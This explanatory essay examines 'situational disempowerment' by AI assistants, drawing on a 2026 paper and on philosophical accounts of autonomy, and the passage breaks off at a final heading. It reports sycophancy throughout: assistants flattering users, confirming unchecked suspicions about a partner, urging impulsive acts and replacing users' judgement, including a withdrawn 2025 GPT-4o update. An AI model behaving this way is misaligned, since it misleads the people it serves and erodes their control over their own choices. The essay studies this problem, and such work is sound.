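# Situational disempowerment: how distorted choices made with AI assistants can add up to lost control over one's life

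## What situational disempowerment means

Situational disempowerment occurs when, in a particular situation, a person believes things that are false, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts in ways that do not express what they value. *Who's in Charge?* introduced the term to describe something that can happen to people who bring personal questions to AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini). Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain wrote the paper at Anthropic, which makes Claude, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. They released it in January 2026 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that a single episode may look harmless but repeated ones compound, because a person who acts on a distortion then lives in circumstances that it helped to create.

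In an invented example, Ana quarrels with her partner, who has called off a weekend away for the second time. She describes the quarrel to an AI assistant and asks whether he is manipulative. The assistant says yes and advises her to put protecting herself first. When she asks for help writing to him, it drafts a cold, fluent message about boundaries, which she sends unchanged. Nobody has lied to her on purpose, and she asked for nearly everything she got. Anthropic used a similar case when it announced the research, in which a user going through a difficult time asks whether their partner is being manipulative.

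### Why an assistant might agree

To build an assistant, developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage plausibly, but it is not yet much use as an adviser. Developers next refine it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Staff fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers. They then have it answer prompts, score the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to produce more high-scoring kinds of answer and fewer low-scoring ones. Some of the signals come from people's ratings. A common method, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, is to train a separate preference model to predict what people would prefer and use its predictions as the reward. Newer methods also use synthetic examples that developers generate from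 a written specification, but human ratings are still central.

The weakness of these ratings is that users judge an answer, or at most a conversation, soon after reading it. Ana would very likely have clicked thumbs-up that evening, but it would only become clear later, if at all, whether sending the message was a good idea. Training on such ratings can therefore reward sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or frankness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found in experiments that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers higher and trusted it more than people who used a franker one, and were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards.

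In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

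*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Training harder on the reward makes the model agree with a user's false belief more often if agreeing answers are over-represented among the possible answers with the highest reward. This does not happen if answers that correct the user reliably get a higher reward. Training amplifies a bias already in the reward, and a reward learned from human comparisons gets its biases from the people who made those comparisons.

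The evidence on how biased those people are is more mixed than the story suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred with rejected answers in three collections of human ratings. Preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable on average, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and a tie was the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that were sound. For mistaken claims about morals and relationships, the area Ana's case falls in, the results varied by collection. Ordinary users voting on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Crowdworkers in another collection favoured it by 3.4, and annotators in a collection designed to study diverse values leaned slightly against it. The bias therefore seems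 to depend a good deal on who does the rating. User profiles can also add to the problem. When the researchers placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points across 14 models.

Sycophancy explains only part of what happened to Ana that evening, because she asked the assistant for a verdict and then a script, and accepted both. Anthropic observes that real users also mostly hand over their judgement voluntarily, and concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient.

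### The three parts of the definition

The word "situational" deliberately limits the definition to how well a person sees, judges and acts within whatever position they hold. Sharma and colleagues point out that the same person may at different times be a prisoner, a millionaire or a patient with a life-threatening diagnosis. These positions differ enormously in power in the ordinary sense, but in any of them a person can understand their circumstances or have a false picture of them, and can act from their own values or from values that somebody else has pressed on them. The narrow definition also suited the data, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single chat transcripts, which show little of anyone's wealth, rights or prospects.

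Under this definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions (or actions taken for them) are misaligned with those values. An interaction with an assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person further in any of these directions.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs if a conversation with an assistant leaves this person believing that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. The person's decision may be sincere, but it rests on a false belief about the site.

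Now suppose the person has the facts right and believes the forest is ecologically significant. During the conversation they come to believe, without noticing the pressure, that economic needs should override environmental protection. This is value judgement distortion. It distorts the person's sense of what matters to them, which the paper calls "valueception", citing the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist. It would equally be value judgement distortion if an assistant nudged someone towards conservation against their own values.

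Action distortion can occur even when a person's beliefs are accurate and their values are their own. Suppose someone has an accurate view of a forest and wants to protect it, but is short of time and has an assistant draft a public comment. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, their action is distorted, whether the cause was manipulation or error.

Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across situations, as opposed to passing preferences. They also treat values as something each person has to discover for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering the user even if that judgement is good. The definition depends heavily on what makes a value a person's own, which philosophers dispute.

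Ana's evening may involve all three distortions. She may now believe something false about her partner. She may have put "protect yourself first" ahead of a value she holds more deeply, such as talking things through. The message may not reflect what she thinks or how she would have put it.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to rate conversations, and their instructions to it explain how to tell the categories apart. Confident claims about what another person thinks, feels or will do count as factual, so an unfounded "he is doing this to control you" belongs under reality distortion. "You deserve better" is a moral claim and belongs under value judgement distortion. The word Ana asked about, "manipulative", fits both categories because it describes what her partner is doing and condemns him for it. Sharma and colleagues expect such overlaps and allow a conversation to count under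 more than one heading. They also distinguish between an assistant agreeing with a user's judgement and making its own. If Ana writes that her partner was selfish and the assistant agrees, the value judgement is hers, but if the assistant declares on its own initiative that he is incapable of meeting her emotional needs, the judgement is the assistant's.

Action distortion applies to what the instructions call value-laden matters, such as personal relationships, major life decisions, and moral or political questions, but not to technical work. Under these rules, a student who hands in a science essay written by an assistant has cheated but has not suffered action distortion, while a student who does the same with an ethics essay has suffered it mildly. The distinctions can be fine, as in advice about jobs. "Take this job because you said you value stability" applies a value the user has already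 stated. "Take this job because it pays more" adds a premise about money that the user may never have accepted, so it distorts a value judgement as well as directing an action.

### Potential and actualised disempowerment

A reader could not tell from a transcript of Ana's conversation whether any of this happened to her, because it contains one side of a quarrel and almost nothing about what she values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the distortions, whether or not it happens. A conversation has potential for reality distortion when the assistant could mislead someone, for instance by confirming a suspicion it cannot check. It has potential for value or action distortion when the user hands over moral judgements or value-laden decisions.

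They explain the idea with the example of a doctor and a patient. The doctor controls access to prescription drugs and is also the expert who tells the patient what is wrong. The doctor therefore has power over both the patient's options and the patient's understanding of their own health, which creates a potential for disempowerment from the first appointment. This potential is as great with a scrupulous doctor as with a bad one, so pointing it out is not an accusation. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Medicine manages the risk with ethical training and principles such as patient autonomy.

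Actualised disempowerment is a distortion that has taken place. Conversations sometimes contain signs of it, as when a user comes back and writes "I can't believe I listened to what you said", resents having ignored a gut feeling, or reports having acted on a false belief. The absence of such signs proves little. Ana might regret her message for a year without telling the assistant, or never regret it because she still believes what the assistant told her.

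The paper also rates conversations for four "amplifying factors", conditions that do not amount to disempowerment but were expected to accompany it. Authority projection means that the user treats the assistant as a superior or final guide, which makes them more willing to seek and follow its guidance. The rating instructions require explicit ranking, such as "you know better than me". Frequent requests for advice do not count, nor does typing "you are an expert lawyer" merely to steer the answer. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the assistant, as with a close friend or romantic partner, which may lead the user to put pleasing it ahead of their own interests. Reliance, which the paper labels "reliance and dependency", means needing the assistant to function well in daily life. Vulnerability covers distressing circumstances, such as a mental health crisis, a major life change or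 isolation, that can make a person easier to influence and less able to evaluate what they hear.

None of these is necessarily bad. Patients treat doctors as authorities, usually with good reason. The authors chose these four because they stood out in early analyses and a rater can spot them in a single transcript, but they do not present the list as complete. On the night of the quarrel, Ana is somewhat vulnerable and shows no sign of the other three. If she comes back after every argument, and one day writes that she trusts the assistant's view of her partner more than her own, she will be showing signs of others too.

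### What the notion leaves out

Many of the effects people fear from technology, such as changed behaviour and lost skills, are not in themselves situational disempowerment. If an assistant suggests that Ana sleep on difficult messages before she sends them, and she takes up the habit, her behaviour has changed but she is no worse off. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so still gets where they mean to go. On their account, losing a skill is disempowering only when that skill is integral to seeing accurately, sensing what matters or acting on it.

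The paper likewise avoids pathologising deference, such as when children defer to parents or some adults choose relationships in which they cede authority to another person. The test is whether the deference leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions. The paper adds that deference can still create potential for harm, especially without informed consent or safeguards.

Situational disempowerment is broader than a loss of agency, the ability to act effectively in the world, because a person can be highly effective in serving values that someone pressed on them. Ana, for example, could act on such values and succeed in ending her relationship. The concept is also broader than inauthenticity, because someone can judge and act entirely from their own values while badly mistaken about the facts. If Ana has always prized honesty, and she honestly confronts her partner about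 something he did not do, she is acting authentically but on a false belief.

Bad luck can also keep someone's life from matching their values. The paper describes someone who values deep, lasting friendships, reads the people around them correctly and invests in them, but lives too far from friends who have other priorities. This person is not situationally disempowered. A mismatch between someone's life and their values is therefore weak evidence that anything distorted their choices, which matters for any argument about accumulated harm.

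The term is easy to confuse with gradual disempowerment, a risk that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) had described a year earlier in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Douglas and Duvenaud worked on both papers. The earlier one is about humanity's control over its institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has much more reason to care what they want than one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. As AI replaces people in this work, humans could lose any meaningful ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

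That is disempowerment in something close to the everyday sense, and it can occur without the situational kind, or the other way round. A citizen who sees clearly that her vote no longer counts, minds about it and protests is situationally empowered but has no power. Ana can be situationally disempowered in her own relationship even in a society that humans still run. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could arrive with or without much of the situational kind, but they describe one way the situational kind could contribute to it. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the people in those teams are situationally disempowered, and the teams win anyway because they are faster or more capable, a growing share of important work will reflect values that purely human teams would not have chosen.

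### Does every wrong answer disempower?

Everyone holds some false beliefs, so taken literally, the definition means that everyone is always situationally disempowered to some extent. It seems to apply just as broadly to interactions. For example, if an assistant tells Ana the wrong closing time for the post office and she believes it, her beliefs become less accurate.

One reply is that the phrase "to the extent that" makes disempowerment a matter of degree, and a wrong closing time is a very small degree of it. That is fair, but the definition has no scale, so we can't use it to tell whether a hundred trivial errors outweigh one serious error about a partner's character. Sharma and colleagues say they chose these three parts because a failure in any of them can lead people to do things they later regret. That reason is more helpful, because it suggests that a false belief matters as much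 as the decisions that depend on it.

Under the rating instructions, raters similarly consider how confidently the assistant made a claim and whether the user pushed back, and they treat errors about health, child safety, legal trouble or large sums of money as more serious than errors about entertainment. The instructions also exclude some errors, including incorrect code and wrong calculations. That exclusion is hard to derive from the definition. If an assistant miscalculates whether Ana can afford the rent alone, and she moves out because of the figure, she has acted on a false belief about her own life. The exclusion makes sense as a way to keep ordinary malfunctions from swamping the data, but it is less convincing as an account of what disempowers people.

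Elsewhere, the ratings are broader than the definition. Failing to challenge a misperception counts against an assistant even when the user's belief has not changed.

Whether reality distortion occurs can also depend on luck. Suppose Ana's partner really is manipulative. The assistant had heard only one account of one quarrel and wasn't justified in being sure, but because her belief is true, no reality distortion has occurred, only the potential for it. Readers who feel that something still went wrong are probably thinking about who made the decision. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, treats whether a decision is the user's own as a separate concern from accuracy. Sharma and colleagues can address that concern only through the parts of their definition about values and actions, which is one more reason why so much depends on what they mean by "authentic".

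### Outcomes and abilities

The paper states that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". The person with the badly drafted forest comment still has the capacity to write a better one, even though something has gone wrong. This distinction is sensible for one afternoon but looks more doubtful over ten years of using an AI assistant.

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) instead defines disempowerment as a loss of power, where power is the retained ability to make outcomes different. More exactly, a person's power is what they can still guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser tells them. Oberman gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone.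 The driver's goals have not changed, but the habit of not overruling the assistant has grown. For Sharma and colleagues, this is the same as the GPS case, and there is no disempowerment as long as the driver arrives where they want to go. For Oberman, the driver has lost power even if the adviser never abuses its position, because the driver now depends on it not to. Ana's single message is roughly the reverse case. It may be a clear case of situational disempowerment, but one evening's advice need not change much how far her behaviour follows the assistant.

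Sharma and colleagues still include abilities in parts of their account. In the passage about friendship, they write that situational empowerment depends on "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond", which is in tension with the slogan about outcomes. Their description of severe action distortion potential includes a reduced capacity to make decisions. They list reliance as an amplifying factor partly because it can indicate an eroded capacity for independent decision-making. Anthropic's announcement goes further and describes disempowering interactions as ones that reduce people's *ability* to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements and act on their values. In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues consider treating valueception, the capacity to sense what matters, as something an assistant could disempower directly, but they decide to focus on its effect on the judgements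 people make.

Their wording does allow the reply that a lost skill disempowers when it is integral to perceiving, valuing or acting well, as the ability to make up one's own mind about a partner surely is. The loss then shows up under the definition whenever Ana misjudges something she would once have judged correctly. But it does not show up while the advice stays good. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a user who, over long use, stops formulating her own reasons, tolerating indecision and consulting people who might disagree. If the assistant happens to serve her well, her beliefs are accurate and her actions suit her values. Under the definition, she is then not disempowered on any given day, unless her judgements count as inauthentic simply because she no longer forms them herself. The problem would appear only once the advice turned bad or stopped, and by then she might long since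 have lost the ability to do without it.

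## What makes a value or a choice a person's own

Parents, friends, churches and novels all help to form everyone's values, so a value can be a person's own without being free of influence. An account of authenticity has to explain why some influences give people values of their own and others do not. Philosophers usually treat this as part of the theory of personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of conditions for autonomy. Competency conditions require a person to be able to reason, control themselves and avoid systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require the desires and values they act on to be their own.

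Discussions of AI and autonomy often mix worries about authenticity with worries about agency. Authenticity is about a person's values and how they came to hold them, while agency is about whether they have real options and can carry out their choices. A prisoner may have wholly authentic values but very little agency. Sharma and colleagues hold that a prisoner can still be situationally empowered, so they can't explain situational disempowerment as a shortage of options. To explain it, they need a way to tell when a value is no longer a person's own.

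### Four people

The rival accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to particular people. The most famous example is Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the people he wants to see and moves to another city for his job, giving her own friendships little weight. She rarely forms values of her own, and puts his first when she does. She is happy and proud to live this way. Hill asked whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance in *Servility and self-respect* (2012; first published in 1973). Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, makes her case hard by stipulating that nobody threatens her and that she is not settling for the best of a bad set of options. He concedes that few real marriages of this kind are so free.

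Suppose Ana has kept consulting her AI assistant for a year. She has left her partner, changed jobs and moved away. She used to value talking things through, but now she values independence, and she is content.

A novice enters a monastery and promises to obey his teacher in everything, from what he eats to when he sleeps. He knows what the promise involves and wants to make it.

Finally, Ben notices that money is missing from a joint account. An assistant helps him go through the bank statements. They show that his partner has been lying to him about a debt for years, and he leaves the relationship.

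### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an account based on how a person's desires relate to one another. Course notes from Pomona College give his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be the one that moves the person to act. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand her patients, without wanting the craving to make her take the drug. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

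Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants some other desire to win, so he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The "wanton" addict has cravings but no view about whether they should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it, but he takes it of his own free will because he wants his desire for it to move him. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) described the underlying capacity as standing back from one's own mind, noticing what one feels, and approving or disapproving of it.

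Applied to autonomy, this idea means that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it wholeheartedly. By this standard, the deferential wife's wish to serve is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes the philosopher Andrea Westlund on how unambivalent the wife is. Ana's independence is also her own, because she likes the person she has become.

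If a first-order desire is authentic because a second-order desire approves of it, something must also make the second-order desire authentic, and the same problem arises at each higher level. Frankfurt said that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that stopping there was arbitrary, and Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later called his own account of such commitment "terribly obscure".

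Manipulation is the more serious problem here. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and the subject's approval of it, and the subject would then meet every condition. Conversation can have a milder effect of this kind. If an assistant tells Ana that wanting distance from her partner is healthy, it encourages both the wish and her approval of it. Frankfurt wrote that people can feel a lack of freedom when they realise that the match between their will and their second-order volitions is "only a happy chance". This suggests that the origin of the match matters, but the structure of a person's desires at one moment does not reveal that origin.

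### How the value came about

Gerald Dworkin's solution was to put conditions on how a person reflects. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, his 1988 account requires "procedural independence", meaning that the person reflects without psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion or unacceptable social conditioning, but may then value anything. The hypnotist's subject fails this test, and the novice passes it if nobody pressured him.

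Procedural independence is a good description of what Ana needs, but it is harder to say whether she had it, because that depends on what counts as manipulation. In ordinary examples, the manipulator is trying to get something, but an assistant that flatters Ana because of a bias in its training may have no such aim. If manipulation requires an intention to exploit, she may have reflected independently throughout. But if it includes any hidden influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, a year of flattery could qualify even though nobody planned it.

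Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, offers a more definite test, which applies to one trait or value at a time. A person is not autonomous with respect to a trait or value if they would feel deeply alienated from it when they reflected on it knowing how it developed. His example is a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would lead her to disavow the cause, her autonomy is in question.

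A person is alienated from a trait, in the sense used here, when they feel constricted by it as though by an outside force, are less than fully moved by it, and want to reject or change it. People can mildly regret a trait, feel ironic about it, or feel torn about it without being alienated from it. They can also accept a trait while disliking how they acquired it, as when someone thinks their parents were too strict but accepts the character that strictness produced.

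To apply the test to Ana, suppose she rereads the whole year of conversations. In January she defends compromise. The assistant praises each step away from it, and by December she calls it weakness. If she winces at the flattery but concludes that she needed the push, her independence is her own. It is not her own if she feels that she argued herself out of something she loved, with the assistant's encouragement, and wants it back. Her present contentment doesn't show which reaction she would have, because she has not yet reread the conversations.

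Christman adds that the reflection must be free of factors that guarantee its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that leaves little room for questions. This condition matters for people who think things over with an assistant. If Ana asks the same assistant to interpret the transcripts, and it reassures her that she has grown, her calm acceptance is weak evidence that the change is her own.

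The test has weaknesses, several of which Christman discusses. Reflecting on a value or commitment can damage it. He imagines someone announcing at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner, who has reason to be shaken even if she decides to keep it. People can also reach the wrong conclusion when they reflect. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue, but his sense of duty to his estranged wife leads him to describe the feeling to himself as friendly concern. His jealousy is a better guide to what he cares about than his considered opinion.

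In a further objection recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Benson describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that beauty is part of a person's worth. The idea runs so deep that she probably would not have resisted it even if she had been aware of it taking hold. An influence can be too thorough to produce alienation, and such influences are the ones we would most want to detect.

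### What the person chooses, and who is in charge

Objections like Benson's have led some philosophers to doubt that any purely internal process is enough for autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who surveyed the field in 2000, use the label "relational autonomy" for accounts that treat people as socially embedded. The label covers quite different claims. On a causal version, relationships help or hinder the development of abilities such as critical reflection, which few people would deny. On a constitutive version, certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so a person who can reflect flawlessly might still lack it.

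"Strong substantive" accounts limit what a person can autonomously choose. They rule out a preference for slavery or subservience, however carefully the person has considered it, so they imply that the deferential wife isn't autonomous. Garnett thinks this answer has a serious problem. A country can govern itself badly and still be self-governing, and the same seems true of a woman who runs her life on false beliefs about the standing of wives. Anyone who says that her false values make her non-autonomous has to explain why they don't simply make her mistaken. Appealing to a "true self" doesn't help either, since she may have no deeper values that conflict with her deference.

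"Weak substantive" accounts of autonomy don't restrict what a person chooses, but they require some self-respect or self-trust. Another of Benson's examples is an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a physician she trusts, treats her temperament as hysteria. She comes to agree with him, for reasons the medical establishment supports. Her reasoning is intact, but she no longer feels competent to answer for what she does, and Benson concludes that she has lost autonomy. A user who tells an assistant that it understands people better than the user ever will may be in a similar position, even if the assistant's advice is sound.

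Marina Oshana goes further and argues that autonomy depends partly on a person's situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that autonomous people have actual power over the important matters in their lives. A feudal serf lacks this power because the lord has it, even if the serf likes the lord. Oshana therefore makes agency, as distinguished from autonomy earlier, a requirement of autonomy, so her account is a poor match for situational empowerment.

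Garnett himself proposes that self-rule means, at least in part, not being ruled by someone else. Whatever her husband wants, the deferential wife treats his wanting it as a weighty reason to do it. A robber's victim has the same sort of reason to do what the robber wants, but only because the robber has threatened him. Following an expert is different, because Garnett follows his doctor's judgement about his health rather than her wishes. If she recommended one medicine, and he then discovered that she had a grudge against him and privately thought another was best for him, he would take the other one.

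By this standard Ana mostly resembles a patient. She takes the assistant's advice because she thinks it is right, and would have no reason to take it if she didn't. Garnett accepts that relying on somebody's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but he leaves the explanation to theories of testimony. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users call the assistant "Master" and ask its permission, and Garnett's account applies more directly to them.

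### Values as something to discover

Sharma and colleagues do not adopt any of these theories. Their idea that a value holds across situations comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They hold that people must discover their own values, a view they call "participatory". They compare this view with the psychotherapy of Carl Rogers, which they describe as restoring people's capacity to sense their own values and act on them.

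Schwartz and Rogers would treat the deferential wife's deference differently. It guides her in every situation, so it looks like one of her values in Schwartz's sense. A therapist following Rogers would want her to sense what matters to her, and probably wouldn't accept deference as the whole answer. The word "discover" suggests that the values were already present, whereas "participatory" suggests that people partly make them while looking for them. If they do, Ana spent the year making values as well as finding them, and it is hard to say how much of the making was hers.

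The idea is still a useful guide to how an assistant should behave. An assistant can ask what a user cares about, or describe a choice in more than one way, without deciding for them. But the idea needs something like Christman's account before it can be used to test whether a particular value is authentic.

### Where the verdicts differ

In the table, "yes" means that the person is now choosing autonomously according to the account on the left.

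| Account | Deferential wife | Ana, content after a year of advice | Novice who obeys a teacher | Ben, who learns of the deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order endorsement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procedural independence | Yes, unless her upbringing was unacceptable conditioning | Depends on whether the assistant's influence was manipulation | Yes, if nobody pressured him | Yes, though the lies undermined his earlier choices |
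| Non-alienation from history | Yes, if she would accept her deference knowing its origins | Depends on how she would react to the record of the year | Yes, if he would accept his vow knowing its origins | Yes |
| Limits on content | No | Yes | No, if obedience counts as subservience | Yes |
| Actual power over one's life | No | Yes, if she can ignore the advice | No, while the teacher controls his days | Yes, if he is able to leave |
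| Freedom from another's will | Yes in choosing the life, no in deferring day to day | Yes, unless she treats the assistant's wishes as reasons | Yes in taking the vow, no in obeying | Yes |
| Discovering one's values | Doubtful, because she forms few of her own | Doubtful, if the assistant's judgement replaced hers | Yes, if obedience serves values he has found | Yes, if he decided what the facts meant to him |

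Theorists disagree about the wife and the novice because some care about how people choose and others care about what they choose. A review of Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code that demands unconditional obedience. On some substantive accounts, which look at what people choose, no one can live by such a code autonomously. Christman does not want to define autonomy in a way that excludes traditional ways of life. Sharma and colleagues agree with him here, since they accept that adults may enter relationships in which they cede authority.

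Garnett's split verdict accounts for both intuitions. He compares the wife to a woman who has always dreamt of army life, enlists freely, and then cannot leave her post, and who has therefore autonomously chosen to be less autonomous. This description also fits the novice well, particularly if he is free to go home.

Ana's case is the most important for the argument about AI assistants. The accounts used to criticize the wife's subservience are of little use here, because an independent life with a new job is not subservient. If something has gone wrong, it is in how Ana came to want that life, so anyone who claims she has lost touch with her values needs a historical account. Christman's is the clearest available, because it specifies what would show the claim to be false.

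Ben's case shows that large changes are not suspicious in themselves. Like Ana, he ended a relationship after talking to an assistant, and the two assistants might have described the partners in similar words. But Ben's statements proved the deception, while Ana's assistant had heard only one side of a quarrel. Most theories of authenticity account for this difference only indirectly, through a requirement such as Christman's that people have minimally accurate information. That is a good reason for Sharma and colleagues to treat reality distortion separately.

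### When the influence also changes the judge

Work on adaptive preferences gives a reason for caution if Ana dismisses all this because she has tried her new life and approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its discussion with Jon Elster's version of the fable in which a fox, unable to reach some grapes, decides that he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning, because the fox has found out nothing about the grapes and has unconsciously dropped a desire that was uncomfortable to keep.

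Martha Nussbaum describes real and much graver cases, in which lifelong habit shapes what people accept. Vasanti, a poor working woman in India, thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Serene Khader holds that adaptive preferences can be fully autonomous and are objectionable because they are incompatible with the person's basic flourishing. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may be acting on what she cares about most, although coercion makes her reflections a less reliable guide to what that is.

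Something similar but far milder could happen to Ana. Suppose the assistant encourages her to cancel on friends who drain her, the friends stop calling, and she concludes that she never liked company much. She may have learnt something about herself by trying solitude and finding that it suited her, or she may have given up wanting company because wanting it hurt, as the fox did with the grapes. She would probably say that she never liked company much in either case.

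The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a related problem. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learnt otherwise and also change what they care about. Beforehand, they cannot know how they will value the result. Even if they are delighted afterwards, they are judging by new priorities. Susan Babbitt argues that the deferential wife would need a similar change, a kind of conversion, before she could choose anything other than deference. Without it, Babbitt thinks, she would still choose deference even with full information and a vivid grasp of the consequences, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is.

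Later approval proves little in these conditions, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 95 per cent of people whose values changed authentically later approve of the change, and that 90 per cent of people whose values were distorted also approve, because the distortion altered their standards. If authentic change and distortion are equally likely at the outset, learning that Ana approves raises the probability of authentic change from 50 per cent to only about 51 (95 ÷ 185). On the same figures, regret would be more informative, raising the probability of distortion from 50 per cent to about 67 (10 ÷ 15). Later approval is stronger evidence of authentic change when the influence has altered the person's standards less.

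People's beliefs do seem to become distorted without their noticing in some real cases. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Buijsman argues, using examples from medicine, finance and education, that AI decision support can change people's values without their noticing and so erode their autonomy over time.

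But contentment isn't a sign of distortion either, and a person's earlier views don't automatically override their later ones. Before he saw the statements, Ben would have been appalled at the idea of leaving. Many parents once dreaded having children. If approval afterwards is weak evidence, disapproval beforehand often is too, for the same reason. Anyone who tries to measure the harm has to decide which of the two to use as a baseline.

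### Who may call a satisfied person's values inauthentic?

All this can be criticized as paternalistic. Ana is an adult, she has broken no law, and she likes her life. Hill acknowledged that this complaint had some force against his own examples, because if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, others would seem to have no right to object.

Uma Narayan makes this argument against fellow feminists, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that this restricts their education and movement, but they also value the propriety and standing it brings. Narayan refuses to treat them as dupes. She would call a choice autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces them. By that standard,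 all four people in the table are autonomous.

Whether someone's values count as their own matters in practice because autonomy is supposed to protect people from interference. Calling Ana's values inauthentic weakens that protection and may tempt whoever does so to decide for her. A company that overrode its users' wishes to serve their "authentic selves" would be doing something close to what Sharma and colleagues warn against.

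Autonomy can be judged by more than one standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which few people, if any, achieve. Most adults have basic autonomy, and that is enough to bar others from running their lives. One can think that Ana falls short of the ideal and still accept that the decisions are hers to make. Garnett argues similarly that the deferential wife's life can be criticized for lacking self-direction, even though she was fully entitled to choose it.

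A better reply, at least for Christman's account, is that the test is whether Ana herself would disown the value on learning its history. The opinion of an observer who dislikes independent women doesn't count. Christman adds that we should treat people as the fundamental representatives of their own values even though their self-knowledge is often poor. Westlund's test is whether a person is prepared to hear criticism and respond to it. She imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position, only one of whom is prepared to do this. That woman may be autonomous even if no argument ever persuades her.

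These replies work best in conversation with the person concerned. They are weaker when a researcher or company judges from a distance and has to guess how Ana would react to a history she has never seen. Even a reasonable guess is not Ana's own judgment, so it would be safer to use such guesses to improve assistants than to restrict their users.

The strongest reply is that one can criticize the influence without criticizing Ana. Someone can object to an assistant that flatters her or passes judgment on a man it has never met, whether or not her values are still her own afterwards. Christman argues in another article that discussions of paternalism usually treat a person's autonomy as settled before anyone intervenes, even though the would-be paternalist's own actions can affect whether the person is autonomous. An assistant that Ana consults every day is already one of the conditions under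 which she forms her values, so it has no neutral position to take.

But changing the assistant can also be paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users might like disempowering conversations because of a robust human desire to defer. If Ana asks for an opinion and gets only questions about her values, she may reasonably feel patronised. An assistant could avoid much of this by telling her what it cannot know about her partner, asking what she wants from the relationship, and then giving its opinion if she still wants it.

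## How one distorted choice can shape the next

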